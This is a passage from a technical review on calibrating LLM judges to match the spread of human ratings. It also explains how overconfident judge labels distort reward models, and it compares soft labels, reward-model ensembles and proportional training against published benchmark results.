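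Lyu and colleagues first measured how well such a correction could work when fitted to each test text's own ratings. The best change at one layer cut the average Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.565 to 0.179, or to 0.241 when restricted to eight shared directions. When the method had to predict the change without those ratings, the distance was 0.352. The judge's later layers can therefore produce distributions much closer to the human ones, and most of the difficulty lies in predicting which correction each text needs.

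Part of the remaining distance is noise, because most of these texts had only about three raters. If opinion is split 60/40, even a perfect prediction would be about 0.20 away from the raters' observed split on average.

### Retraining the judge

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, change the weights themselves. The loss, which they set out in the preprint *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), has two parts:

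L = α KL(p′, q) − (1 − α) ln q(majority label)

The first part pulls the judge's token probabilities q towards the human shares. It uses p′, a slightly altered version of the observed shares p, because five annotators give only a rough estimate of the population. Each training step uses the p′ within a fixed distance of p that gives the judge the highest loss. This discourages extreme predictions, because a small change in the shares can greatly increase their loss.

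The second part rewards the majority answer. Chen and colleagues include it to keep the training stable, but it also leads the judge to overstate the majority on divided texts. Without the alteration, the loss is lowest at αp plus (1 − α) on the majority answer. If people split 60/40 and α is 0.8, the target for the majority answer is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%, so a judge that learned it perfectly would still overstate the majority by eight points.

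Chen and colleagues report that their judges matched human distributions better than both GPT-4o and judges fine-tuned on majority labels alone. Their tests covered sentence inference, ratings of summaries and preferences between chatbot replies.

### Results on 14 benchmarks

Lyu and colleagues compared all these approaches on 14 sets of human ratings. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances for Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, averaged over three runs. The per-verdict average is a baseline that uses only the judge's top answer. If that answer is 4, the baseline returns the average human distribution for the training texts that the judge rated 4.

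| Correction | All 14 | ChaosNLI | Consistency of summaries | Moral anecdotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.772 | 0.683 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| NAPHA (better of two versions) | 0.396 | 0.221 | 0.270 | 0.379 |
| Per-verdict average | 0.393 | 0.253 | 0.214 | 0.380 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.375 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.159 | 0.348 |
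| Fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.343 |

Steering beat every output correction on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Across that judge and three others (a Llama, a Gemma and a larger Qwen model), steering had a lower distance than the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though the researchers picked that correction after seeing the test results. Fine-tuning beat steering on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues rebuilt the fine-tuning method from its description because its code was not public, and they gave NAPHA token probabilities instead of the stated percentages its designers had used, so neither result settles how well the original method works.

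The per-verdict average row best shows what the corrections learn. This method achieves about four-fifths of steering's improvement, even though it cannot distinguish a divisive text from an uncontroversial one when the judge gives both the same rating. Most of the improvement in the average score therefore requires very little knowledge of individual texts.

The consistency and fluency benchmarks account for more than half of Dirichlet calibration's average advantage over temperature scaling. Experts gave the top mark in about 85% of these ratings, while the uncorrected judge's distributions were far from theirs. Any method that can learn that people nearly always give a 5 therefore improves enormously, but temperature scaling cannot learn this.

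ChaosNLI gives a cleaner comparison because each test item has 100 raters. There, temperature scaling alone reduced the distance from 0.371 to 0.220, and fine-tuning reduced it only slightly more, to 0.184. Temperature scaling also beat the per-verdict average, so the judge's original probabilities probably contain some information about which items divide people.

The judge does learn something about individual texts from steering and fine-tuning. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the rank correlation between the judge's expected rating and the average human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.579 with steering and to 0.630 with fine-tuning. But this correlation measures how well the judge ranks texts by their average rating, and a judge can get better at that without learning which texts people disagree about.

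Corrections can also worsen predictions that were already good. Lyu and colleagues looked at the quarter of HelpSteer2 texts on which the uncorrected judge was closest to the human ratings, and found that the trained methods made predictions worse for 71 to 84% of them. Some of this is expected because a judge's best results are partly luck, and almost any change will make them worse, but the same thing happens to the agreed pair in the temperature example.

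### Testing for knowledge of individual texts

A developer can test whether a correction captures only the average spread of human ratings by shuffling the corrected judge's predictions. The developer needs texts that were not used to fit the correction, each with several human ratings. They compute the judge's Brier score on these texts, randomly swap the predicted distributions among texts with the same top answer, and compute the score again. Shuffling doesn't change the average spread, so if the score hardly changes, the correction captures only an average.

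In the earlier example, temperature scaling predicted 78.5% for both pairs, so swapping the predictions leaves the Brier score at 0.068. If another correction predicted 65% for the pair that divided raters and 92% for the pair they agreed on, its Brier score would be 0.005, and swapping the predictions would raise it to 0.205.

Three raters per text can be enough if there are many texts, because noise in the ratings adds the same amount to both scores on average. On a rating scale, the developer should exchange predictions only between texts with similar predicted averages, because otherwise the judge gets credit for predicting which texts are better. Running the test on the uncorrected judge is also useful, because correcting the judge's outputs can only use differences between texts that were already in its probabilities.

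Even a correction that passes predicts only what share of the raters will disagree. It does not identify them, and its estimate always describes the pool of people who supplied the ratings.

### How many ratings a correction needs

Output corrections need few labels because they have few numbers to fit. With 100 training texts, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of the score it reached with the full training data on all three benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues tried. More labels help the methods that can learn about individual texts. On DynaSent, a set of sentences labelled for sentiment, the table gives the Brier score, where lower is better:

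| Training texts | Dirichlet calibration | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

The researchers used more human ratings than these numbers show, because they also chose settings using a full set of validation labels. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled a judge's scores using fewer than about 40 human-rated items, they could not tell whether the rescaling helped. Putting the same items in the prompt as examples worked better.

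Steering trains about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning, but it doesn't reduce the human labelling needed and doesn't always save computing time. On HelpSteer2, the whole process took roughly 189 minutes, compared with 210 to 240 for fine-tuning. On ChaosNLI, steering was slower than fine-tuning.

Human labels from one task are a poor substitute for labels from the task being judged. Lyu and colleagues fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to others with the same five-point scale. The average ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 1.096 without correction. Corrections fitted on a different benchmark lowered it to 0.732 for Dirichlet calibration, 0.786 for fine-tuning and 0.850 for steering, while corrections fitted on the same benchmark lowered it to between 0.45 and 0.49. The most flexible methods did best on the benchmark they were fitted on, but did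 worse than the simplest method on other benchmarks.

These results are limited evidence about contested questions, because most of the 14 benchmarks concern the quality of summaries, conversations, chatbot answers or code. One, Scruples, does contain moral disagreement. In it, people vote on who is in the wrong in real-life anecdotes, and the corrections worked after training on 8,000 of them. None of the benchmarks is about politics. It is untested whether a judge corrected on helpfulness ratings would also be closer to people's judgments on a moral or political dispute, and the transfer results give little reason to assume so.

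### Opinion surveys and groups

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) corrected 15 models on 92 questions from three opinion surveys. The method used a regression to predict the human share for each answer from the model's share, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This raised the alignment score, which is based on the earth mover's distance, by an average of 16.3 percentage points. One to ten labelled examples were often enough to get close to the best result, but each example is one group's whole distribution of answers to a question, so it may represent hundreds of respondents.

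Their own illustration shows a limit of this regression, which has no access to the question or to the meaning of the answer. On a question about trust in doctors and nurses, a model gives the four answers 60, 20, 20 and 0%, while people give them 25, 50, 10 and 15%. The regression treats each answer as a separate case, so a model share of 20% is paired with a human share of 50% in one case and 10% in another. From these two cases it can only learn the average, 30%.

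The gain was also larger when the starting score was lower. The average score of the five main models rose from 64.0 to 84.6 for distributions made from five repeated answers, without naming a group, but only from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated percentages.

In some cases the regression seems to have ignored the model's answer. On the World Values Survey questions, the stated percentages of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large scored between 64 and 76 before correction, and all three scored 80.3 after it. Their corrected scores were also identical for people with high incomes (82.2), middle incomes (80.2) and low incomes (82.4). Three different models would be unlikely to match on every group if the regression still used their answers. A regression that ignores its input predicts the same share for every answer option, and it needs very few examples to learn this uniform guess.

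The groups that the models had matched worst gained the most. When the models stated percentages and the prompt named no group, the average score rose from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America and from 74.4 to 85.9 for Southern Africa. It fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe. One weak model, OLMo 2 7B, produced much of the gain. Its score for South America rose from 45.1 to 82.5, while Claude's rose from 88.9 to 89.5.

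A single regression for all groups will tend to have this effect, since it pulls every group towards the same typical relation between model and human shares. Few of the differences for individual groups were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test examples. Kambhatla and colleagues expect a separate correction for each group to help, but they did not test this.

### Correcting an average with a human sample

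Sometimes a developer only needs an average over many texts or people, such as the share of users who prefer a new chatbot's replies. If the developer calculates a confidence interval from thousands of model answers as if they came from people, adding more answers will narrow the interval around the wrong number, because it doesn't reduce the model's bias.

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, show that uncorrected estimates from simulated respondents can be badly wrong. They used respondents that other researchers had simulated with GPT-3.5 to estimate how warmly American voters feel towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The uncorrected intervals contained the real value for only one of the 33 averages from the 2020 election survey. The newer GPT-4o also did poorly on presidential approval, where the uncorrected intervals missed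 the real value in all 48 combinations of date and region. GPT-4o overstated approval in the president's own party and understated it in the other.

A small human sample from the same task can remove the bias. In a hypothetical example, a judge compares two chatbots on 10,000 prompts and predicts that on average 80% of people will prefer the new one. The developer picks 500 of the prompts at random and collects human ratings. On those 500 the judge predicts 79% and people give 61%, so the judge is 18 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. In general,

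estimate = judge's average on all texts + (human average − judge's average) on the sampled texts

This approach is called prediction-powered inference. It is valid however bad the judge is, because the random sample measures the judge's bias directly. A good judge makes the estimate more precise than one from the 500 human ratings alone. If the judge's predictions and the human shares correlate at r across texts, and the judge has rated far more texts than people have, a suitably weighted version of the formula is as precise as using about 1/(1 − r²) times as many human ratings without the judge, or a third more when r = 0.5.

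A judge that predicts the same split for every text has no such correlation and adds no precision, even if that split is right on average. The gain in precision is therefore another sign of whether a correction has learned about individual texts. Lyu and colleagues measured this gain on two benchmarks, with human ratings for 10% of the evaluation texts. Using the uncorrected judge gave the same precision as having 2% more human ratings on one benchmark and 40% fewer on the other. Dirichlet calibration was equivalent to having 21% and 26% more ratings, and steering to having 38% and 39% more. These figures leave out the labels used to train the corrections and choose the weighting, so the total saving in ratings is smaller.

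If nobody has collected human ratings for the new task, Tan and Zrnic suggest measuring the model's errors on earlier tasks. They compared simulated and real averages in the 2016 election survey, then widened and shifted the 2020 intervals to allow for errors of that size. The new intervals contained the real value in 97% of cases, above the 85% target. The method assumes that the new task is the same kind of task as the old ones, which is plausible for a repeated survey but much less so for a new kind of dispute.

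The correction also produced wide intervals, with a median width of 29.8 points on a 100-point scale. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, asking fewer than ten real people would give an interval about as narrow. The results were more useful for comparing chatbots, where the errors of earlier comparisons were smaller. Without correction, intervals based on a reward model's votes contained the human win rate for only 19% of 73 chatbots. The corrected intervals contained it for all 73 and were typically 6.7 percentage points wide.

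Correcting the average does not correct the individual labels. In the hypothetical comparison, the developer knows that about 62% of people prefer the new chatbot overall, but the judge's record for each of the 10,000 prompts has not changed. People could be split 62/38 on every prompt, or they could be unanimous on each prompt and favour the new chatbot on 62% of the prompts. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs several human ratings of the same prompt, or a correction that has passed the shuffling test.

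## Turning verdicts into preference labels

Comparing two chatbots requires only that the judge's verdicts be accurate on average, but a reward model trains on the individual labels. If those labels misstate how divided people are, the reward model learns the wrong strength of preference, and the chatbot is then trained on the rewards it produces.

### From 1,000 verdicts to a reward gap

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of replies, each with a concise reply and a detailed one, and in each pair 60% of people prefer the concise reply. A judge that always picks the majority's choice would be perfectly accurate by that measure and would record 1,000 wins for the concise replies. Asking one randomly chosen person about each pair would instead produce about 600 wins for the concise replies and 400 for the detailed ones.

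A reward model turns these records into scores, usually through the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each reply a reward r and assumes that the share of people who prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the share is p, the reward gap is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)). A share of 60% implies a gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A judge that picks the concise reply 97% of the time favors the right reply but overstates the strength of the preference, since its verdicts imply a gap of about 3.48, more than eight times as large.

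If the judge picks the concise reply every time, no finite gap between the two replies' rewards minimizes the training loss. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard loss for each label as −ln σ(winner's reward − loser's reward). With 1,000 wins and no losses, the average loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.03 at a gap of 3.48, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice, the gap stops growing when training ends or when the labels on other pairs limit it.

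| Source of the labels | Wins for concise | Wins for detailed | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person per pair | 600 | 400 | 0.41 |
| Majority vote of five people | 683 | 317 | 0.77 |
| Majority vote of a very large panel | 1,000 | 0 | no limit |
| Judge that picks concise 97% of the time | 970 | 30 | 3.48 |
| Judge that always picks concise | 1,000 | 0 | no limit |

The table applies to a reward model that responds only to the difference in length and so treats all the pairs alike. For such a model, single votes from different people preserve the split in opinion, even though each label names one winner. Majority voting removes some of the split, and larger panels remove more. A judge that always picks the majority's choice has the same effect as a very large panel.

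The strength of a preference matters when a reply must give up some of one quality to gain another. Suppose 97% of people prefer a reply without a factual error to the same reply with one, and suppose the rewards for accuracy and brevity add up. With the human shares, the reward is 3.48 for accuracy and 0.41 for brevity, so a long accurate reply scores 3.07 higher than a short one with an error. If the judge puts 97% on both preferences, the two replies score the same.

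With three or more replies, getting the strength of a preference wrong can change which reply comes first. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each reply, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by the average share of people who prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count from voting theory. B averages 69.5% against the other two replies and A averages 51%, so B comes first. If the developer converts the shares to majority labels before training, the model instead ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A comes first.

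Neither ranking is simply correct. A majority prefers A in both of its comparisons, but A may be the last choice of the other 49%. Borda favours replies that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards blandness. Borda's ranking also depends on which replies the developer generated, so adding near-copies of one reply can change the order of the others.

Under the formula given earlier, training the chatbot with a penalty of strength β multiplies its odds of giving one reply over another by exp(reward gap / β). If the odds start even and β is 1, the correct gap of 0.41 produces a 60/40 split and the inflated gap of 3.48 produces a 97/3 split.

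As the earlier example showed, a weaker penalty makes the chatbot more one-sided even when the labels are accurate. If all the rewards were eight times too large, a developer could offset the error by strengthening the penalty. But no single penalty restores the balance between brevity and accuracy, because the judge inflated one preference and got the other right.

### Evidence from preference data

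A 60/40 split between annotators is realistic. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average of 63% of annotators chose the majority option in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries.

Small panels make agreement look higher than it is. If four people each flipped a coin, the larger side would average 69% of the votes, and with three people it would average 75%. Agreement in HelpSteer2, which has about 3.5 annotators per pair, is therefore close to what coin flips would produce. Agreement in MultiPref is below that level, probably because of how the researchers counted ties or selected pairs. The Reddit summaries had more than seven annotators per pair, so their 84% is much better evidence of real agreement.

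A majority label can turn a mixed preference into a general rule. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators as a group tend to favour longer replies, but found that individuals often disagree about length. If the longer reply wins most majority votes, a reward model can learn that longer is better without any sign that many people prefer shorter replies. Annotators also disagreed about whether the chatbot should refuse, and often about which of two refusals was better.

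Reward models predict human scores poorly on pairs of replies that divide raters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human scores on 500 pairs. For the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the rank correlation was 0.246 on all 500 pairs and 0.108 on the 325 with the most disagreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.431 to 0.271. Some of this drop is expected, because the average human scores of evenly divided pairs lie close together and small errors can reverse their order. Rank correlation ignores the strength of preferences, so the result doesn't show that reward models exaggerate it.

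Forced choices also discard replies that people find acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge three replies to each of 107 prompts. Three participants saw each prompt and could accept any number of replies. A question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two replies had majority approval, but a single-winner label would keep only one.

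Two or more replies won majority approval on 85 prompts (79%), mostly because participants approved replies so readily. They accepted 65% of replies, and if each approval had been independent of the others, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, but good evidence that a forced choice can record a winner where people would have been content with either reply.

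### Judges and replies with human variation

A judge might also undervalue replies that vary as human writing does. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots to write differently in different situations, such as open chat, search questions and long explanations. They sorted human replies by language, situation and length, and measured the normal range of their linguistic features.

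Their first method, Bucket-SFT, trains on human replies and gives each kind of situation equal weight. Their second, HDPO, adds preference training with a penalty for replies outside the human range. They compared both with the original models, ordinary training on example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

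The table gives the English results. Four people rated 100 replies per method on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges scored replies from 0 to 100, and their figures here are averages over the four chatbots.

| Training | People | Qwen3 30B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.75 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary training on examples | 4.50 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 71.6 | 67.2 |
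| Bucket-SFT | 4.72 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| HDPO | 4.81 | 64.0 | 67.9 |

People rated HDPO highest, slightly ahead of Bucket-SFT, but the Qwen judge ranked HDPO fourth and the Llama judge ranked it third. People rated DPO below the original models, while both judges rated it far above them. In Chinese, the judges rated DPO worst, as people did, but still scored HDPO well below Bucket-SFT.

Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that judges prefer a familiar assistant style or a close match to the reference answer. The judges' instructions lend some support to the second explanation, since they made similarity to a reference one of the eight scoring criteria. But a general bias against human variation should have lowered HDPO's scores for all four chatbots. In English, both judges ranked HDPO first for the Gemma and Llama chatbots, and the low scores came from the two Qwen2.5 chatbots. The HDPO versions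 of those two may have had flaws that a judge penalised but that the human sample of 25 replies per chatbot did not reveal.

If the explanation is right, a developer who chose training data by these judges' scores would remove some of the replies people liked best. Correcting for overconfidence by adjusting the strength of the labels would not restore them.

### Measured and inferred links

Researchers have measured how judges' verdicts relate to human opinion, using both surveys and rated texts. How those verdicts become preference labels depends on the dataset's design. According to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, typical preference datasets collapse several votes into one majority label, and some prominent projects train only on these labels.

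Support for the remaining links is mainly theoretical. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that one-sided labels will produce larger reward gaps, and the policy formula predicts that larger gaps will make the chatbot's replies less varied. Both predictions assume that the models can fit their targets closely. Instruction-tuned models do give less varied answers, which is consistent with this account, but a judge's labels are only one possible cause.

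None of these studies traces a set of labels from a judge to a chatbot trained on them. *PolyAlign* tests judges on finished chatbots, and *Hidden Consensus* stops before training a reward model. A direct test would label the same pairs twice, once with a judge's verdicts and once with individual people's votes, then train a reward model and a chatbot on each set of labels. If theory is right, the chatbot trained on the judge's verdicts would give replies that are less varied and closer to majority tastes.

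### Soft labels

The simplest remedy is to keep the shares. For a pair that splits 60/40, the loss becomes

L = −0.6 ln σ(gap) − 0.4 ln σ(−gap)

which is lowest at a gap of 0.41. The reward model no longer gains anything by increasing the gap beyond that.

Errors in a judge's estimated shares carry over into the soft labels. A soft label of 97/3 from an overconfident judge still implies a gap of 3.48. Developers can use judges that have been corrected or trained to estimate these shares, but these also make errors. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.0764 for a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to match preference distributions. This is a root-mean-square error of about 28 percentage points, although some of it may be noise in the reference.

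*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares a classifier trained on hard labels with one trained on soft labels. Both used HateXplain, a dataset in which three people marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Both classifiers matched the majority on about 80% of posts with full agreement and 58% of divided posts. On posts that split people between "hate speech" and "offensive", the soft-label classifier was less confident in its errors, with an average confidence of 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the hard-label classifier.

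Muhumuza and colleagues count this as a failure of soft labels because accuracy did not improve. But a two-to-one majority among three people could easily change with three different people, so even a good classifier can't be very accurate on such posts. Soft labels should lower confidence, and it is disappointing that they lowered it so little. The study also used text classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

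Like the forced choices discussed earlier, the shares of people who prefer each reply can't distinguish near-indifference from strong opposing preferences, even when those shares are correct. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests Gaussian reward models that could in principle distinguish them, since they predict a standard deviation for each reply as well as an average reward. However, doubling both the gap between the average rewards and the standard deviations leaves the predicted split of votes unchanged, so votes on a pair of replies cannot determine both. The developer needs other information, such as how strongly each person prefers a reply.

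### Several reward models

A single reward model always ranks the concise reply first, however small the gap. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore train a set of reward models. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of replies A and B, the share of reward models that rank A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. Five equally weighted reward models could match a 60/40 split exactly if three ranked the concise reply first and two ranked the detailed one first.

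The set of reward models can be small. If a developer could draw k people at random and copy each person's preferences into a separate reward model, the average squared error on a 60/40 pair would be 0.24/k. With eight reward models it would be 0.03, compared with 0.16 for a single model that always votes with the majority. Nobody can observe a person's full preferences, so the researchers build the set step by step. They fit one reward model to the human shares, fit the next to the remaining error, then readjust the weight of each vote.

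The researchers tested sets of up to eight reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. Two to four were enough to beat the best possible result for a single reward model that casts one vote, and the gains faded after about six. That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a single vote ignores the size of the reward gap. A single reward model with a gap of 0.41 would also predict a 60/40 split correctly if the researchers converted the gap to a probability instead of a vote. So the experiment shows that several reward models can represent a split through their rankings, but not that they estimate it better than one reward model with soft labels.

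A developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to the votes. Each additional reward model adds the expense of training another chatbot. The votes don't reveal which real groups exist, because many different combinations of people can produce the same shares. If the shares come from a judge that puts 97% on the concise reply, the set of reward models will learn to reproduce that 97/3 split.

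### Population-proportional training

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a chatbot to give each answer with a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Reward training without a penalty always favours the more popular answer. If people choose between answers A and B, a drop in A's support from 51% to 49% would switch the chatbot from always answering A to always answering B.

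Pairwise comparisons limit how well any method can recover the spread of opinion. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair again splits 50/50, but B is now the favourite of half the people. No method that uses only the pairwise shares can distinguish these populations.

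Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is each answer. People whose favourite is A prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed A's lowest share against any other answer. The method gives each answer a probability in proportion to this limit. Two answers that split 60/40 get probabilities of exactly 60% and 40%. The three answers above each get a third, including the one that is nobody's favourite in the first population.

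The researchers scored the results by dividing each answer's probability by the share of people whose favourite it was, then taking the lowest ratio. A score of 1 would mean that every answer's probability matched its share. On film rankings from 1,297 people, the method scored 0.49 and standard reward training scored 0. But people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training.

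The language-model results were weaker. On invented preferences about colours, the method scored 0.09 and DPO scored 0.00. In a test of reply style, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, the method scored 0.50 and DPO scored 0.38. Neither test used real people's votes, so there is still little evidence that the method works for a chatbot and a divided human population.

Proportional answers also aren't always what users want. If 60% of users want concise replies, a chatbot that is concise at random 60% of the time will satisfy 52% of users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that is always concise will satisfy 60%. Choosing at random preserves variety across replies, but it doesn't match each reply to the user's preference.

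### Sending divided items to people

A developer can let the judge label pairs on which people agree and pay people to rate the rest. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend flagging contested posts for human review because one of their classifiers, which had a separate output for each annotator, had low confidence (0.50 on average) when it made errors on them. That average doesn't show how many uncontroversial posts the classifier would also flag.

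An overconfident judge undermines this plan because its confidence scores don't identify which items to send to people. If it puts 97% on the majority answer for every 60/40 pair, a rule that sends pairs below 90% to people will send none of them. Disagreement among several judges is not a reliable substitute, because it only weakly tracked human disagreement in the study of news summaries.

Filtering preference labels by the judge's confidence can also hide disagreement. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) notes that developers often filter synthetic labels this way without checking whether the confidence scores are accurate for people with different values. If the judge is overconfident, the filter keeps contested pairs and treats them as settled. Accurate scores would cause the filter to remove those pairs, so the reward model would learn nothing about the choices that divide people. Developers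 can avoid both outcomes by sending contested pairs to human raters, but only if the judge's confidence has proved accurate when checked against human ratings.

### Should labels reproduce the spread?

One argument for reproducing the spread of opinion is that majority labels leave out people who disagree with the majority. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators want direct replies and 40% want caveats. A chatbot trained on the overall preference suits the second group badly, and it suits a person worse with each preference on which they are in the minority. If three 60/40 preferences are independent, a chatbot that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of people.

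Gârbacea's proposed solution is personalisation, which needs more than percentages. A 60/40 label shows what share of people want caveats, but not who they are or whether the same people also want longer replies. Her argument therefore supports keeping each annotator's votes, linked by an identifier. A language-model judge that returns only percentages cannot supply that information.

The opposing case is that human preferences are often a poor guide to what an AI system should do. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should train for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. It cites evidence that raters reward replies that agree with them, even when the raters are wrong. If 40% of people prefer a reply that confirms a popular misconception, a soft label gives that reply credit it doesn't deserve.

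This is a strong objection to treating every split as legitimate, but it doesn't support majority labels. If 60% of people prefer the misconception, a majority label rewards it even more than a soft label does. For a question with a checkable answer, the remedy is to label by correctness, regardless of how opinion splits.

Some disagreement is also error, which soft labels preserve along with opinion. Suppose 97% of people prefer A but one annotator in ten clicks the wrong button. The observed share falls to about 88%, and the reward gap falls from 3.48 to 1.95. *PEBS* (2026) points out that annotators use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, and this can create disagreement too. If one person gives replies A and B scores of 80 and 70, and another gives them 50 and 40, both prefer A by ten points. But comparing the first person's score for B with the second person's score for A would suggest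 that B is better.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gârbacea wants personalisation within universal safety limits. Kazeev and Phan accept variation in language, conventions and a wide range of value trade-offs, as long as it respects their minimum standards. They mainly disagree about what those standards cover. For example, one annotator may see a cautious refusal as a safety requirement and another as an unhelpful style. Counting votes doesn't settle which it is, and someone has to decide that before the labels mean anything.

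Even supporters of pluralism do not always want a chatbot to mirror the population's opinions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues say that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. They add that too many refusals make a chatbot less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can still be framed in a biased way.

Recording a split and training a chatbot to reproduce it are separate decisions. A developer who stores the share favoring each response can still apply majority rule or a written standard later, but no one can recover the shares from the winners alone. This is a good reason to keep the spread in the labels for contested items, whatever the final objective, if people supplied the shares or the developer has checked them against people's answers. If a judge's untested guess goes into the dataset as 60/40, later users may mistake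 it for the result of a human vote.

### Choosing a label for each item

A developer who has to label a new set of pairs can work through them as follows.

1. Check whether a fact or a written rule settles the comparison. If so, label by that standard, using a judge that has passed a test on the same kind of item. Treat dissent as a possible error and review it, but don't store it as a preference.
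2. If no standard applies, name the population whose preferences the label should represent. If the topic is so sensitive that the chatbot should stay neutral, write a rule for neutral replies and return to the first step.
3. Have several people from that population rate a random sample of the pairs, with a tie option. Include pairs on which the judge is very confident, because that is where an overconfident judge hides disagreement.
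4. Run the shuffling test on the sample. If the judge passes, store its corrected percentages as soft labels and mark them as estimates.
5. If the judge fails the test, use it only for kinds of pairs on which the human sample showed near-agreement. Send each of the others to several people, or to one person if only the overall split across many similar pairs matters, and keep every individual vote.
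6. If most people choose the tie option, store a tie or leave the pair out. A forced winner would teach the reward model a preference that people don't have.
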